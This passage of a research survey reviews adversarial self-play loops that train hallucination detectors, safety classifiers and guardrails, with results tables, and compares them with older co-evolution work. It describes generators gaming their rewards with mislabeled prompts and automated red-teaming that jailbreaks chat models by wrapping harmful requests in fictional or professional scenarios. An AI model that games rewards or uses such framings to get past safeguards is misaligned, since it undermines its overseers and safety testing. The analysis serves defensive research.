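| Gates only | 0.333 | 277 of 500 | 7 of 10 |
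| Penalty only | 1.000 | 500 of 500 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 1.000 | 500 of 500 | 0 of 10 |

Without the gates, the generator earned full reward, but none of the ten outputs read per variant was a real hallucination (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 31 percent). With both the gates and the penalty, nine of ten were real (about 55 to almost 100 percent), and with the gates alone, seven of ten were. The gates clearly made a difference, but the sample is too small to show whether the penalty did, since nine and seven out of ten are compatible with the same underlying rate. It is also too small to rule out a label error rate of 40 percent among the fully protected generator's outputs.

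The average of 1.000 is puzzling, because the reward formula cannot produce more than 0.9 with ten tries. The variants without gates may also have lacked the zero rule. In that case, the ablation removed two protections at once, and the gates alone may account for less of the difference.

Full protection left little usable training data, since only 18 percent of the generator's outputs earned a positive reward and could go on to train the detector. Yang and colleagues did not train a detector on the unprotected outputs, so their ablation measures only the damage to the data.

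### Three rounds, and a generator that stayed fixed

After the generator's turn, the detector trains on a set split evenly between generated hallucinations and answers that keep to the passages. The team selects the hallucinations by scoring them with the previous detector. The base model writes the other answers, and the team filters them against the answer key. The detector receives a reward for each correct verdict.

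On RAGTruth, the version of the detector that writes out its reasoning had an F1 score of 70.1 (out of 100) after training on human labels alone, and 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3 after successive rounds of self-play. The share of hallucinations it missed, averaged over the three kinds of text, fell from 36.9 to 27.6 percent, while the share of its flags that were correct fell from 79.6 to 77.2 percent.

Nearly three quarters of the gain came from descriptions written from structured data, where F1 rose from 72.2 to 81.4. Self-play helped least on question answering, the only task in the synthetic data, where F1 rose from 69.7 to 71.1. The detector's reasoning may still have improved in a general way, as Yang and colleagues argue.

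A simpler detector that gives only a verdict did better throughout. It scored 78.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same human-labelled dataset and 80.5 after one round of self-play. With a Llama model as the base instead, one round raised the score from 77.3 to 78.4. A developer who has human labels and needs only a verdict can therefore realistically expect to gain one or two points from self-play.

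Such gains could come from extra detector training rather than from the changing generator, so the team ran a control that kept the generator fixed and gave the detector the same amount of training. The control used a 4-billion-parameter base model and LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 tests of whether sources support claims.

| Average F1 on LLM-AggreFact | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
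|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed generator | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |
| Evolving generator | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

In the first round, the fixed generator did nearly as well as the evolving one. In the second round, the detector trained with the fixed generator got worse on all 11 tests, by almost 22 points on one set of meeting summaries. Yang and colleagues conclude that the detector improves over several rounds because the generator evolves.

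The control shows that continued training on a fixed generator's output can be harmful. It is weaker evidence of how much evolving the generator helps, because a developer who watched an out-of-loop test set would have stopped after round one, with a score of 83.3. The evolving generator beats that score by 1.1 points. The team also didn't try simpler remedies for the collapse, such as new questions, several different prompts or replay.

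Yang and colleagues do not establish why the detector collapsed. Label error is one possible reason. Once the detector catches nearly all the real hallucinations from a fixed generator, its repeated attempts at each one earn the same reward, so it learns nothing from them. It would then learn mostly from the cases where its verdicts still vary, and an unusually large share of those cases would be mislabeled. A human check of the second-round training data could test this.

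Even with the evolving generator, the detector did not improve on every test. Its average F1 rose, with gains on eight of the 11 tests, but its F1 on the test drawn from RAGTruth, the source of its first training data, fell from 93.5 to 92.4 and then to 88.1. This looks like forgetting, although with only one training run, the drop could be due to chance.

### A reward with no label gate

Ilin and colleagues supply part of what is missing from that ablation by training a classifier on the output of a generator whose reward had no label gate. The classifier has 300 million parameters and the generator has 7 billion. The team used one prompt to request unsafe text and another to request safe text, and labeled each output according to its prompt. The design is inspired by generative adversarial networks, an older method in which a generator and a detector train against each other.

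The reward was the classifier's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the assigned label. Suppose the generator writes a difficult unsafe prompt, and the classifier gives the label "unsafe" a probability of 30 percent, for a loss of 1.2. If the generator instead writes an obviously harmless prompt under the same label, the classifier may give "unsafe" a probability of 1 percent, for a loss of 4.6. The mislabeled prompt therefore gets almost four times the reward of the difficult one. The reward in Hallucination Self-Play at least has an upper limit, and it drops to zero when the detector never agrees with the label.

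The generator soon exploited this. When the expected gains didn't appear, the researchers read the generated text and found unsafe prompts labeled "safe" and safe prompts labeled "unsafe". Of the five prompts labeled "safe" that they print, one asks for a way to manipulate people into believing that something is happening. Another asks for a history of mass shootings in the United States, the kind of harmless but sensitive request a classifier should learn from. A third asks only, "Can you show me how to do it myself?", which nobody could label without knowing what "it" is.

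The team measured the effect on ToxicChat, a dataset of toxic and harmless user prompts. The table's second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how well the classifier ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones across all thresholds, while F1 depends on a single threshold.

| Training | F1 on ToxicChat | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets after cleaning | 0.686 | 0.737 |
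| Plus output of a generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus one stage with the loss as reward | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus two stages with the loss as reward | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator on hard examples, without any reward, improved the ranking but lowered F1, perhaps because the threshold was in the wrong place. The second stage of reward training lowered both, leaving the ranking worse than before the classifier was trained on any generated text from this loop. Wrong labels are the likely cause, given what the researchers found when they read the data. However, they didn't measure the share of wrong labels or run a control with an untrained generator and the same 10,000 examples.

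On three other datasets, the classifier trained with the fine-tuned generator gained 0.02 to 0.035 in F1. Ilin and colleagues don't report results for the reward-trained generator on those datasets, so the only evidence about the reward itself comes from ToxicChat. They say gains tend to level off after one iteration.

The generator also collapsed quickly under two reinforcement learning methods with weaker constraints when the rewards lacked variety. Its output included a long row of stars, a jumble of repeated "and"s, and code comments repeating the same remark. The version in the table was penalized for moving away from the previous generator, which limits such breakdowns. But the penalty does little to prevent fluent, harmless prompts with the wrong label, because the generator can produce them without changing much.

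The same team had label checks available. For synthetic data produced without the loop, it took a majority vote among several language models acting as judges. It also tried keeping only the synthetic prompts whose embeddings were close to those of real prompts in the same class. On ToxicChat, the embedding filter raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 and the area under the curve from 0.56 to 0.79, with less training data. These figures come from a different set-up and shouldn't be compared directly with the table. Still, the filter produced a much larger gain there than the reward ever did, and the team could have combined the two.

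### Judging a mistake by its consequences

In mathematics, a label gate can test whether an error stops a model from solving the problem. The generator in SPC receives a correct step from a partial solution, chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step to make it subtly wrong. Another language model then tries several times to finish the problem from the original step and several times from the altered one. SPC keeps the pair only if the model succeeds in at least 75 percent of its tries from the original step and in none from the altered one.

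This gate is strict and doesn't require a judge to read the step. However, it works only for problems with a known final answer, and it excludes mistakes from which the solving model sometimes recovers. The detector, which Chen and colleagues call a critic, then decides whether the altered step is correct. The generator receives +1 if the step passes the gate and fools the critic, and −1 otherwise.

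Training starts with human labels here too. Both models begin from a 7-billion-parameter base model and first learn from PRM800K, a large collection of solution steps that people labelled as correct or incorrect. GPT-4 helped prepare this material, so the critic also learned partly from a stronger model. The tests use human labels as well.

On ProcessBench, a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 76.8 percent after one round and 77.7 percent after two. On DeltaBench, which contains much longer chains of reasoning than the critic's training data, it rose from 54.9 to 58.8 and then 60.5 percent.

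On DeltaBench, the critic became worse at catching mistakes. It caught 64.0 percent of incorrect steps before self-play and 52.8 percent after two rounds. Its average score still rose because it accepted 68.2 percent of correct steps, up from 45.9. On PRM800K, the first round had the opposite effect. The critic caught 86.1 percent of mistakes, up from 74.2, but accepted only 59.4 percent of correct steps, down from 67.8. After the second round, it caught 76.9 percent of mistakes and accepted 74.8 percent of correct steps. A single round of self-play can evidently change a detector's threshold substantially, and in different directions on different data.

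In the second round, the researchers first ran the updated generator against the updated critic, the natural way to run such a loop. The generator won only 13.2 percent of the time, and training on the resulting data lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8 to 72.0 percent. The researchers then ran the updated generator against the original, weaker critic, and it won 32.5 percent of the time. Training on that data together with the first round's produced the final score of 77.7 percent.

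Chen and colleagues suspect that the lopsided game led to overfitting, and compare the situation to that of a chess player who needs opponents of similar strength. Their result fits poorly with the basic idea of a loop that follows the detector's current blind spots, because an outdated detector was the better guide to useful cases. It also resembles the collapse in Hallucination Self-Play, where the detector deteriorated once the generator had become too easy for it. However, SPC has no fixed-generator control, so its gains could come partly from additional training on any valid examples.

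The researchers tested what happens when the gate no longer shapes the generator's training. Normally, steps that fail the gate count as losses. When the researchers left those failures out and trained the generator only on steps that had passed, its pass rate fell to 12.1 percent, from 21.5 percent before any self-play. With the failures included, the pass rate rose to 33.6 percent after two rounds. Removing invalid cases from the detector's training data is therefore not enough, because the generator also needs to lose reward for them or most of its output will be wasted.

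### Labels inherited from a seed

A safety classifier has no final answer to check, so some teams give each generated case the label of a real one. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a multilingual guardrail this way. The generator takes a prompt labeled safe or unsafe and writes a new prompt in the target language that should keep that label. The generator is then trained to favor prompts that the classifier labels differently from the inherited label, with prompts the classifier gets right as examples to avoid.

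Inheriting the label ties each case to something real, unlike an instruction to "write an unsafe prompt". But a translation that loses the harmful part of a request still keeps the label "unsafe", so the classifier appears to be wrong when it correctly answers "safe". Deng and colleagues mention filtering and self-judgment as practical additions to the method, and these have to catch such cases.

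This loop handles old data more cautiously than the others do. The training set keeps all the original examples and adds only misclassified synthetic ones, and the classifier trains from scratch on the whole set each round, which is a form of replay. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese-language guardrail with a similar loop, also merges generated cases with its original training data. It grades each case by both the classifier's prediction and a separate quality score, so a high error alone does not determine how the generator uses that case.

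### RADAR and written feedback

In RADAR, the generator receives criticism in words, because a score alone shows that it failed but not why. The generator is a language model of about 4 billion parameters that rewrites real news articles with a factual change, such as a different person, a wrong number, a reversed outcome, a false cause or an invented detail. The detector is a small classifier that can also consult three related articles from a collection of about 811,000.

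When the detector catches a fake, the system finds the five words that most influenced the decision. The generator's base model then explains why the article looked fake and suggests changes, and the generator receives this advice when it rewrites the same article in the next round. The system also keeps a small store of rewrites that the detector rated at least 60 percent likely to be real, and gives the generator one of them as an example.

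The generator's parameters hardly change in RADAR. After each round, Ma and colleagues make a single training update on one successful rewrite, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, for a total of five updates on five articles over five rounds. The generator adapts mostly through its prompt, so RADAR is closer to steering by choice than to steering by reward. The generator also had too little opportunity to drift for the experiments to show whether the penalty prevents drift.

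Each round produces 500 fakes from the same 500 seed articles and pairs them with 500 newly sampled real articles. Ma and colleagues ran two controls with a fixed generator. In one, the detector trained once on 2,500 fakes, the same total as in RADAR. In the other, it trained over five rounds with 500 fakes per round.

The test data came from another research group's collection of real and fake articles. Scores are the percent probability that the detector ranks a random real article as more plausible than a random fake one, so guessing would score 50. The team repeated the experiment with three different generators, and the ranges below cover all three. The third column shows results on fakes written by GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training.

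| Training, with article search for the detector | Main test | Fakes by an unseen generator |
|---|---|---|
| All fakes at once, fixed generator | 64.1–71.3 | 58.8–65.9 |
| Five rounds, fixed generator | 68.3–71.4 | 63.2–66.5 |
| RADAR | 74.2–75.6 | 69.2–69.6 |

RADAR beat both controls on both tests with every generator. It outscored the control that used a fixed generator for five rounds by 2.8 to 6.8 points on the main test and by 3.1 to 6.2 points on fakes by the unseen generator. This is the best evidence among these studies that what a detector learns from an adapting generator carries over to another source of attacks.

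Part of that advantage may come from the related news articles that RADAR's generator also receives as models of style. Ma and colleagues do not state whether the fixed generators received them too. Without the articles, the scores of RADAR's generator fell to 71.9, 65.4 and 72.0, compared with 71.4, 68.3 and 69.9 for the fixed generators over five rounds. If the fixed generators also worked without them, this comparison is the fairer one, and it shows no consistent benefit from adaptation.

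For all three generators, removing the written feedback lowered the score by 1.6 to 3 points, and removing the stored examples lowered it by 2.3 to 4 points. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how much results vary between training runs, so differences of this size are only suggestive.

RADAR has no step that verifies its labels. It counts every rewrite as fake because the prompt asked for a fake, and no person checked whether the facts had changed. In one printed pair, commuters tell the *Gulf News* that a price change will affect their budgets. In the rewrite, motorists tell the *Khaleej Times* the same thing in different words. Changing the newspaper makes the report false, but the claim about household budgets is intact, and a detector could hardly identify the rewrite as fake without finding the original.

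The written feedback can also make wrong labels more likely. In another example, the original article reports that the cause of an explosion is unknown, and the rewrite blames a faulty gas line. The feedback advises the generator to keep the uncertainty if the investigation is ongoing. A generator that followed this advice would restore the true report, but the system would still label it "fake". If the detector then correctly judged the article to be real, the system could store it as a successful example.

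## Measurements of narrowing inside the loop

A generator steered toward a model's errors can keep succeeding while it writes fewer and fewer kinds of cases, and the model's test scores don't show this. A related failure in older image and text generators is called mode collapse. The most direct measurements of narrowing in loops that target a model's errors come from Microsoft researchers, who trained generators to write attacks on a chat model and compared the attacks before and after training.

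### Attack diversity retention

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, defines a measure called attack diversity retention. The generator writes eight attacks for each behaviour on a list, where a behaviour is one harmful request from a public benchmark. The spread for a behaviour is the cosine distance between the embeddings of two attacks on it, averaged over all pairs (28 if all eight attacks are usable). Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

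retention = the trained generator's spread, summed over behaviours ÷ the untrained generator's spread, summed over the same behaviours

If the average spread falls from 0.30 before training to 0.19 after it, retention is 0.19 ÷ 0.30, or 0.63, so the generator has lost 37 percent of its original spread. A retention of 1 means no change, and a value above 1 means the attacks have become more varied. By convention, Tava counts a value below 0.75 as narrowing.

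Other researchers count categories instead. Yu and colleagues use entropy, and *ASPIRE* (2026), which searches for weaknesses in AI agents, also uses the probability that two randomly drawn successful attacks belong to different categories. As in the earlier budget example, such counts miss unlisted categories and repetition within a category, while embedding distance doesn't require a list of categories.

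Retention also has weaknesses. Rewording an attack moves its embedding, so retention can rise without any new kind of attack. Attack length also affects retention. Before any training, pairs of short attacks in Tava's study were 0.239 to 0.261 apart on average, and pairs of long ones only 0.196 to 0.208, so a generator that switched from short attacks to long ones and changed nothing else could have a retention of about 0.8. Because the measure compares only attacks on the same behaviour, a generator that used the same eight tricks for every behaviour could keep a retention of 1.

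### AdvGRPO and its few framings

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a chat model against each other in a system called AdvGRPO. Both models learn by comparing each attempt with the average of a group. GPT-4.1 scores the chat model's answer for relevance, harm and detail, and a high score rewards the generator and counts against the chat model. The chat model also receives harmless requests and is rewarded for answering them well. The two models take turns, ten training steps at a time.

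The generator tended to settle on a few framings. The chat model became much safer on three of four public test sets. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell, for example, from 18.8 to 4.7 percent on HarmBench and from 23.7 to 1.7 percent on WildGuardTest. It fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent on the fourth set, DAN, a family of jailbreak prompts that circulated among users and looked unlike the generator's attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may be the reason, but they did not test this by training a second chat model against a more varied generator.

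Results for one rival method give some reason to doubt this explanation. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that its generator became slightly more varied with training, as its diversity score rose from 0.8320 to 0.8661. Yet in the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a chat model trained with that method still failed on 36.6 percent of DAN prompts. The diversity score and the failure rate come from different base models, so they do not refute the explanation, but more variety in the generator did not obviously bring more protection. The self-play study also reports that the new attacks were more surprising to the original model than its own attacks were. That is weaker evidence of variety, because a generator that repeated one unusual attack would also produce surprising text.

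As Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their generator, its entropy fell, meaning that it spread its probability less evenly over possible next tokens (words or parts of words). They tried two remedies. The first added a bonus for entropy over the first five tokens whenever the average had dropped too low. The second rescaled the training updates to try to keep total entropy constant. They trained three generators for 200 steps against an unchanging GPT-4.1, one with no remedy and one with each of the two.

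The balancing method left the average embedding distance at 0.30, the same as without a remedy. The bonus raised it 13 percent, to 0.34, but lowered attack success from 83.9 to 73.4 percent, and a slightly larger bonus made the generator's text incoherent. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the bonus had mostly changed the settings of the scenarios, and that the generator still placed every harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. The distance had increased without any structurally new kind of attack, which is the weakness of the measure described above.

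Both remedies encourage varied wording, which does not necessarily produce varied strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the reward causes the narrowing, because it favours whichever framing works reliably and gives the generator no reason to try another. Their set-up may also have contributed, since the generator's prompt described an attack strategy and part of its reward depended on following that prompt. They mention training with several such prompts but did not test it.

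### Retention over 24 updates

Tava removed that complication by giving the generator no strategy descriptions and rewarding it only for success, as judged by a classifier that reads the chat model's answer. The generator, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours at each update. After every second update, Tava trained the chat model, Phi-4-mini, to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answers the attacks had drawn from it.

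Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, with 24 generator updates and 12 chat model updates in total. Tava measured retention on 26 other behaviours and scored the attacks for those behaviours against the original chat model, so that the chat model's progress would not hide the generator's.

| Run | Retention after 12 rounds (95% interval) | Retention matched for length | Behaviours where the first attack succeeded, before and after |
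|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

The generators became far more successful but lost more than a third of their spread. A developer tracking only the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the narrowing.

Retention did not fall steadily. In run 1, it jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second. A study that stopped there would have reported that training makes attacks more varied. None of the six checks after rounds 4 and 8 met Tava's criterion for narrowing, so a single before-and-after comparison is of little use unless it is made late enough.

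Longer attacks account for part of the result. By the last update, the average attack was 1.2 to 2.1 times its original length. Comparing only pairs of similar length raised retention to about 0.7, and the upper bounds of the intervals for these adjusted values were all between 0.75 and 1. The adjustment is rough because most of the later attacks in two of the runs fell into a single open-ended band of long texts.

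Tava also sorted the successful attacks automatically into seven families. The share of successes that presented the request as fiction or as a hypothetical rose from 14 percent in the first few updates to 63 percent in the last few, but the runs differed a great deal. At the end of run 1, that family made up 79 percent of successes, while in run 3 no family had more than 32 percent and four had a substantial share. Counting families would have made run 3 look reasonably varied, but retention was almost the same in both runs, meaning that the attacks on each behaviour had moved about as close together in run 3 as in run 1. In one run, according to a later analysis, the families became more evenly mixed while the distance between attacks of the same family on the same behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

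The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Tava decided to stop after seeing retention below the threshold in all three runs, though the budget was also a reason. Tava never scored the behaviours held back for a final test. The three runs also use the same 26 behaviours, so their close agreement is weak evidence about other requests.

### Six possible causes

The first study had no run with a frozen chat model, so it could not show whether training the two models against each other caused the narrowing. Tava added such a run in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which compares three conditions with one run each: co-training as before, a frozen chat model, and co-training with the generator's learning rate halved. One iteration is one generator update, so iteration 24 corresponds to the end of the first study.

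| Condition | Retention at iteration 12 | Retention at iteration 24 | Successful attacks at iteration 12 | Successful attacks at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen chat model | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Co-training, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The generator narrowed sooner with a frozen chat model than with a co-trained one, though by iteration 24 the two conditions were too close to tell apart. This is evidence against the explanation that narrowing occurs because the chat model learns to refuse older attacks, leaving the generator with only a few that still work. If that were the cause, freezing the chat model should have prevented the narrowing.

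Training the chat model plausibly delays narrowing, but it is harder to say by how much, because only one run kept the chat model frozen. Tava's estimate is about six iterations, but the co-trained run may have narrowed unusually slowly. At the same point, the three runs of the first study had retentions of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. The average for all four co-trained runs is 0.76, which reduces the gap to the frozen condition from 0.40 to about 0.27. The two conditions also differed by 0.16 at iteration 2, before the chat model's first update, when their settings were still identical.

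The lower learning rate also delayed narrowing, partly because this generator had learned less. At iteration 12 it had kept nearly all its spread, but only 16 percent of its attacks worked. When Tava compared iterations at which 40 to 50 percent of attacks worked, average retention was 0.75 with the lower rate, 0.68 with the frozen chat model and 0.93 with ordinary co-training.

Tava examined six possible causes in all:

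| Possible cause | Finding |
|---|---|
| The chat model learns to refuse older attacks | Not necessary, since narrowing came sooner with a frozen chat model |
| Some attacks work better than others from the start | True in every condition, for unknown reasons |
| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Plausible, but without a direct test |
| Each update uses only a sample of the attacks | Ruled out, because the sample was as varied as the whole |
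| A few very large updates push the generator off course | Not the main cause, since narrowing also occurred with small updates |
| The measure falls for other reasons, such as length | Explains part of the fall |

The second and third causes would work together. With a success-only reward, an attack earns 1 if the judge marks it as successful and 0 if not. The training method then scores each attack relative to the group of attacks on the same behaviour, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. When 4 of 16 attacks succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If three of the successes use one trick and the fourth uses a new one, all four get the same score, so the common trick is reinforced three times and the new one once. If the next batch contains more of the common trick, the imbalance grows.

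Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. The average distance between them was 0.70 to 0.93 times the distance between all usable attacks on the same behaviours, whereas a random selection would give a ratio of about 1. Successful attacks were already more alike at the first iteration, when the untrained generator had written them, and in all 72 updates of the earlier runs.

Attacks were also more likely to succeed if they resembled earlier successful ones. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same behaviour from the previous iteration. Over iterations 2 to 12, new attacks succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often if that earlier attack had succeeded. The difference was just as large with a frozen chat model, so past successes can guide a generator even when the model it attacks isn't changing.

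In the co-trained condition, 83 to 88 percent of the generator's attacks eventually began with the same four words. A measure of overlap between three-word sequences barely changed over the same period, because attacks on the same behaviour had shared few such sequences to begin with. A developer relying on that measure would have missed the narrowing.

Tava did not measure whether the updates made particular winning attacks more likely, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the three earlier runs, attack families that were over-represented among the winners did not reliably become more common in the next iteration, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. In the newer runs, the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.65. Changing the reward, for instance by adding a bonus for attacks that differ from the rest of the group, would be a more direct test.

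The results also depend on the single classifier that judged which attacks had succeeded, and no person checked its decisions. If it tended to mislabel harmless answers as harmful when the request had a fictional setting, the generator may have been converging on the classifier's mistakes more than on the chat model's weaknesses. All the distances also depend on one embedding model.

The chat model was also a weak opponent. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimisation steps, and resembling an earlier winner helped an attack at least as much after an update as before. In the last four iterations of co-training, 57 to 65 percent of the generator's attacks still worked on the current chat model. When an attack keeps working, training puts little pressure on the generator to change it. Retraining a detector thoroughly each round might reduce narrowing, or it might make the generator jump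 from one narrow set of attacks to another. Neither of Tava's studies tests these possibilities.

Neither study involves a detector. The arithmetic of the success-only reward applies to any generator that earns a fixed amount for fooling its opponent, including the one in SPC, which receives +1 or −1. It is an open question whether such a generator narrows as fast against a model that only assigns labels.

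### How often a generator finds a new kind of harm

The closest measurement for detectors themselves is older and comes from a single pass of generation. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a generated case belonged to a kind of harm absent from the generator's examples. The target was the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a public service for screening online comments. The study used a dataset in which people had labeled toxic comments as insults, threats, obscenity, sexually explicit remarks or attacks on someone's identity.

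The researchers held out one of the five kinds of toxic comment at a time and gave each method 25 comments of the other kinds to rewrite. A language model, PaLM 2, then judged whether each result belonged to the held-out kind. The ranges in the table cover all five kinds.

| Method | Fooled the classifier | Belonged to the held-out kind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 6–20% | 10–34% | 0–2% |
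| Rewriting with a small language model (Polyjuice) | 35–49% | 5–14% | 0–5.4% |
| Naming a kind of toxicity first, then rewriting to fit it | 22–32% | 14–26% | 1.2–5% |

At best, about one comment in twenty was of a new kind and also fooled the classifier. The methods that fooled the classifier most often tended to stay closest to the kinds they started from. For example, when attacks on identity were held out, 57 percent of PaLM 2's comments fooled the classifier if the model first explained why a comment was toxic and then disguised it. Only 4 percent of the comments produced this way were attacks on identity, and none of those fooled the classifier.

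Even these figures may be too high. Swapping synonyms should rarely turn one kind of toxic comment into another, yet PaLM 2 classified up to 34 percent of the comments produced this way as the held-out kind. Its labels matched human labels only 76 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the kind, so some of the apparent discoveries are probably classification errors. The figures also come from repeated samples of 50 comments, in which 5 percent is two or three comments.

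A held-out kind of toxicity was also new only in the sense that it was missing from the 25 examples. It was already a category in a public dataset, and a harm that nobody has listed is presumably harder to find. The generator's general knowledge was a better source of unfamiliar cases than the examples were. When the generator drew up its own list of 25 kinds of toxicity and the researchers sampled five from it, about 26 percent of the comments produced by the third method were attacks on identity, compared with 13 percent when the kinds came from the comment being rewritten.

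Lal and colleagues did not retrain the classifier, so their study cannot show whether the share of new kinds falls from round to round. Generators have also improved greatly since 2024 and might now do better. No later study seems to have repeated the measurement.

More recent work on guardrails has tracked attack success instead. *FORK* (2026) improved a guardrail and an attacker in turn, then tested every saved version of one against every saved version of the other. The guardrail improved in the early rounds, and then overall attack success stayed between 32.7 and 37.5 percent. The guardrail's third update was more vulnerable to the attacker's second version than to its third or fourth, which suggests that the later attackers had lost something useful. But the tests used only the 65 pairs from training, and the attacker's reported gains from one version to the next amount to one to three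 cases. Chen and colleagues also saw attack success level off in HASTE, almost immediately after the first round. Such a plateau can mean that the attacks have become repetitive or that the generator has run out of easy gains, and a success rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

Some developers look for unfamiliar harms outside the generator. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail deployed by the security company Sangfor. The system embeds real conversations and picks out clusters unusually far from known examples. Staff then decide whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how people use the product, or noise, and the generator expands only the clusters they confirm. Embedding distance is less risky here because people check whether an unusual text is a new kind of harm or just new wording.

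## Earlier experiments with adversarial training, co-evolution and self-play

Loops in which one program looks for another program's failures are much older than language models. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers built them for sorting procedures, image classifiers and games. In these areas a computer can easily check whether an answer is right, because a list is either in order or not, and the rules of Go determine the winner. Researchers could therefore run some of the loops for thousands of rounds with hardly any label errors. Many of the loops failed anyway, so their failures must have causes other than label errors.

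### Test cases that evolve

A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. It has to sort every possible list, and designers try to use as few comparisons as possible. For lists of 16 numbers, they lowered the record from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used simulated evolution to search for networks that sort lists with few comparisons. His program scored each of 65,536 networks on a random sample of lists, discarded the worse half, and recombined and randomly altered the rest to produce the next generation. The best network it found needed 65 comparisons, a disappointing result that Hillis attributed to two problems. The population settled on a few imperfect designs and stopped improving,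 and after the first few generations almost all the surviving networks sorted most of the test lists, so the tests no longer separated better networks from worse ones.

He then let the tests evolve too. Each member of this second population, which he called parasites, was a set of 10 to 20 lists. A parasite was paired with a network and scored a point for each list the network failed to sort, and high-scoring parasites multiplied. With parasites, the best network needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, whereas runs with parasites showed no such tendency after tens of thousands. Hillis's explanation is that when many networks share a flaw, lists that expose it multiply until those networks lose their advantage, which keeps the population varied.

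A parasite could not earn points through a wrong label, because any list is a valid test and the correct result is the same numbers in order. Hillis also had a perfect test outside the co-evolution loop. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so 2^16 (65,536) tests are enough to prove that a network for 16 numbers is correct. *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge's 2004 doctoral thesis on co-evolution, reports that Hillis ran this complete test on the best network of each generation. Nobody can check a detector of harmful prompts this way, because it would have to be tested on every possible prompt.

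Hillis gives the best result for each method but no figures for variation between runs. He also tried changing the test lists over time without evolving them, but doesn't report how well that worked. Some of the improvement from 65 to 61 comparisons could therefore come from changing the tests rather than from targeting the networks' flaws. The fixed-generator controls in Hallucination Self-Play and RADAR address the same question for detectors.

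### Cycling and loss of contact

Evolving tests did not always work as well as they did for Hillis. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied why, using games simple enough that the experimenter can see each player's true quality. In the simplest game, a player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The evolutionary algorithm scores each player only by how often it beats its opponents, not by its number.

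Noble's lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes an experiment with two populations of 25 players. When each player faced 15 opponents, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each faced only one, the populations periodically disengaged, meaning that one side became so much better that it won every contest. All the players on the winning side then have a perfect score and all their opponents have zero, so the scores no longer favour better players on either side, and both populations drift. A generator trained by reward is in the same position when the detector catches everything it writes. The second round of SPC came close to this.

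Cycling is a different failure, which can occur when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose each player has two numbers, and two players are compared only on the number where they are closest, with the higher value winning. Player A has 10 and 60, B has 40 and 50, and C has 20 and 40. On the second number, A beats B by 60 to 50 and B beats C by 50 to 40. But C beats A by 20 to 10 on the first number, although C is the weakest overall. A loop can therefore move from C to B to A and back to C, even though each new player beats the one before it. In a version with ten numbers per player, this rule sometimes lowered true quality.

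A detector could cycle if training on encoded attacks weakened it against role play, and training on role play then weakened it against encoded attacks. The miss rate on the latest attacks would still fall after every round. One way to detect cycling is to test the best player of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations. FORK similarly tests every saved guardrail against every saved attacker.

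Rosin and Belew (1997) proposed a remedy, the hall of fame. The program saves the best player from each generation, and new players face a sample of these old champions as well as current opponents. If A, B and C are all in the hall of fame, each wins one contest and loses one against the other two, so cycling among them brings no advantage. A player with 50 and 70 beats all three and stands out immediately. Rosin and Belew tested the method on the games Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. According to Hester, in the course slides *CS344M Autonomous Multiagent Systems*, their runs stopped when the program reached perfect play, whereas detectors have no such endpoint.

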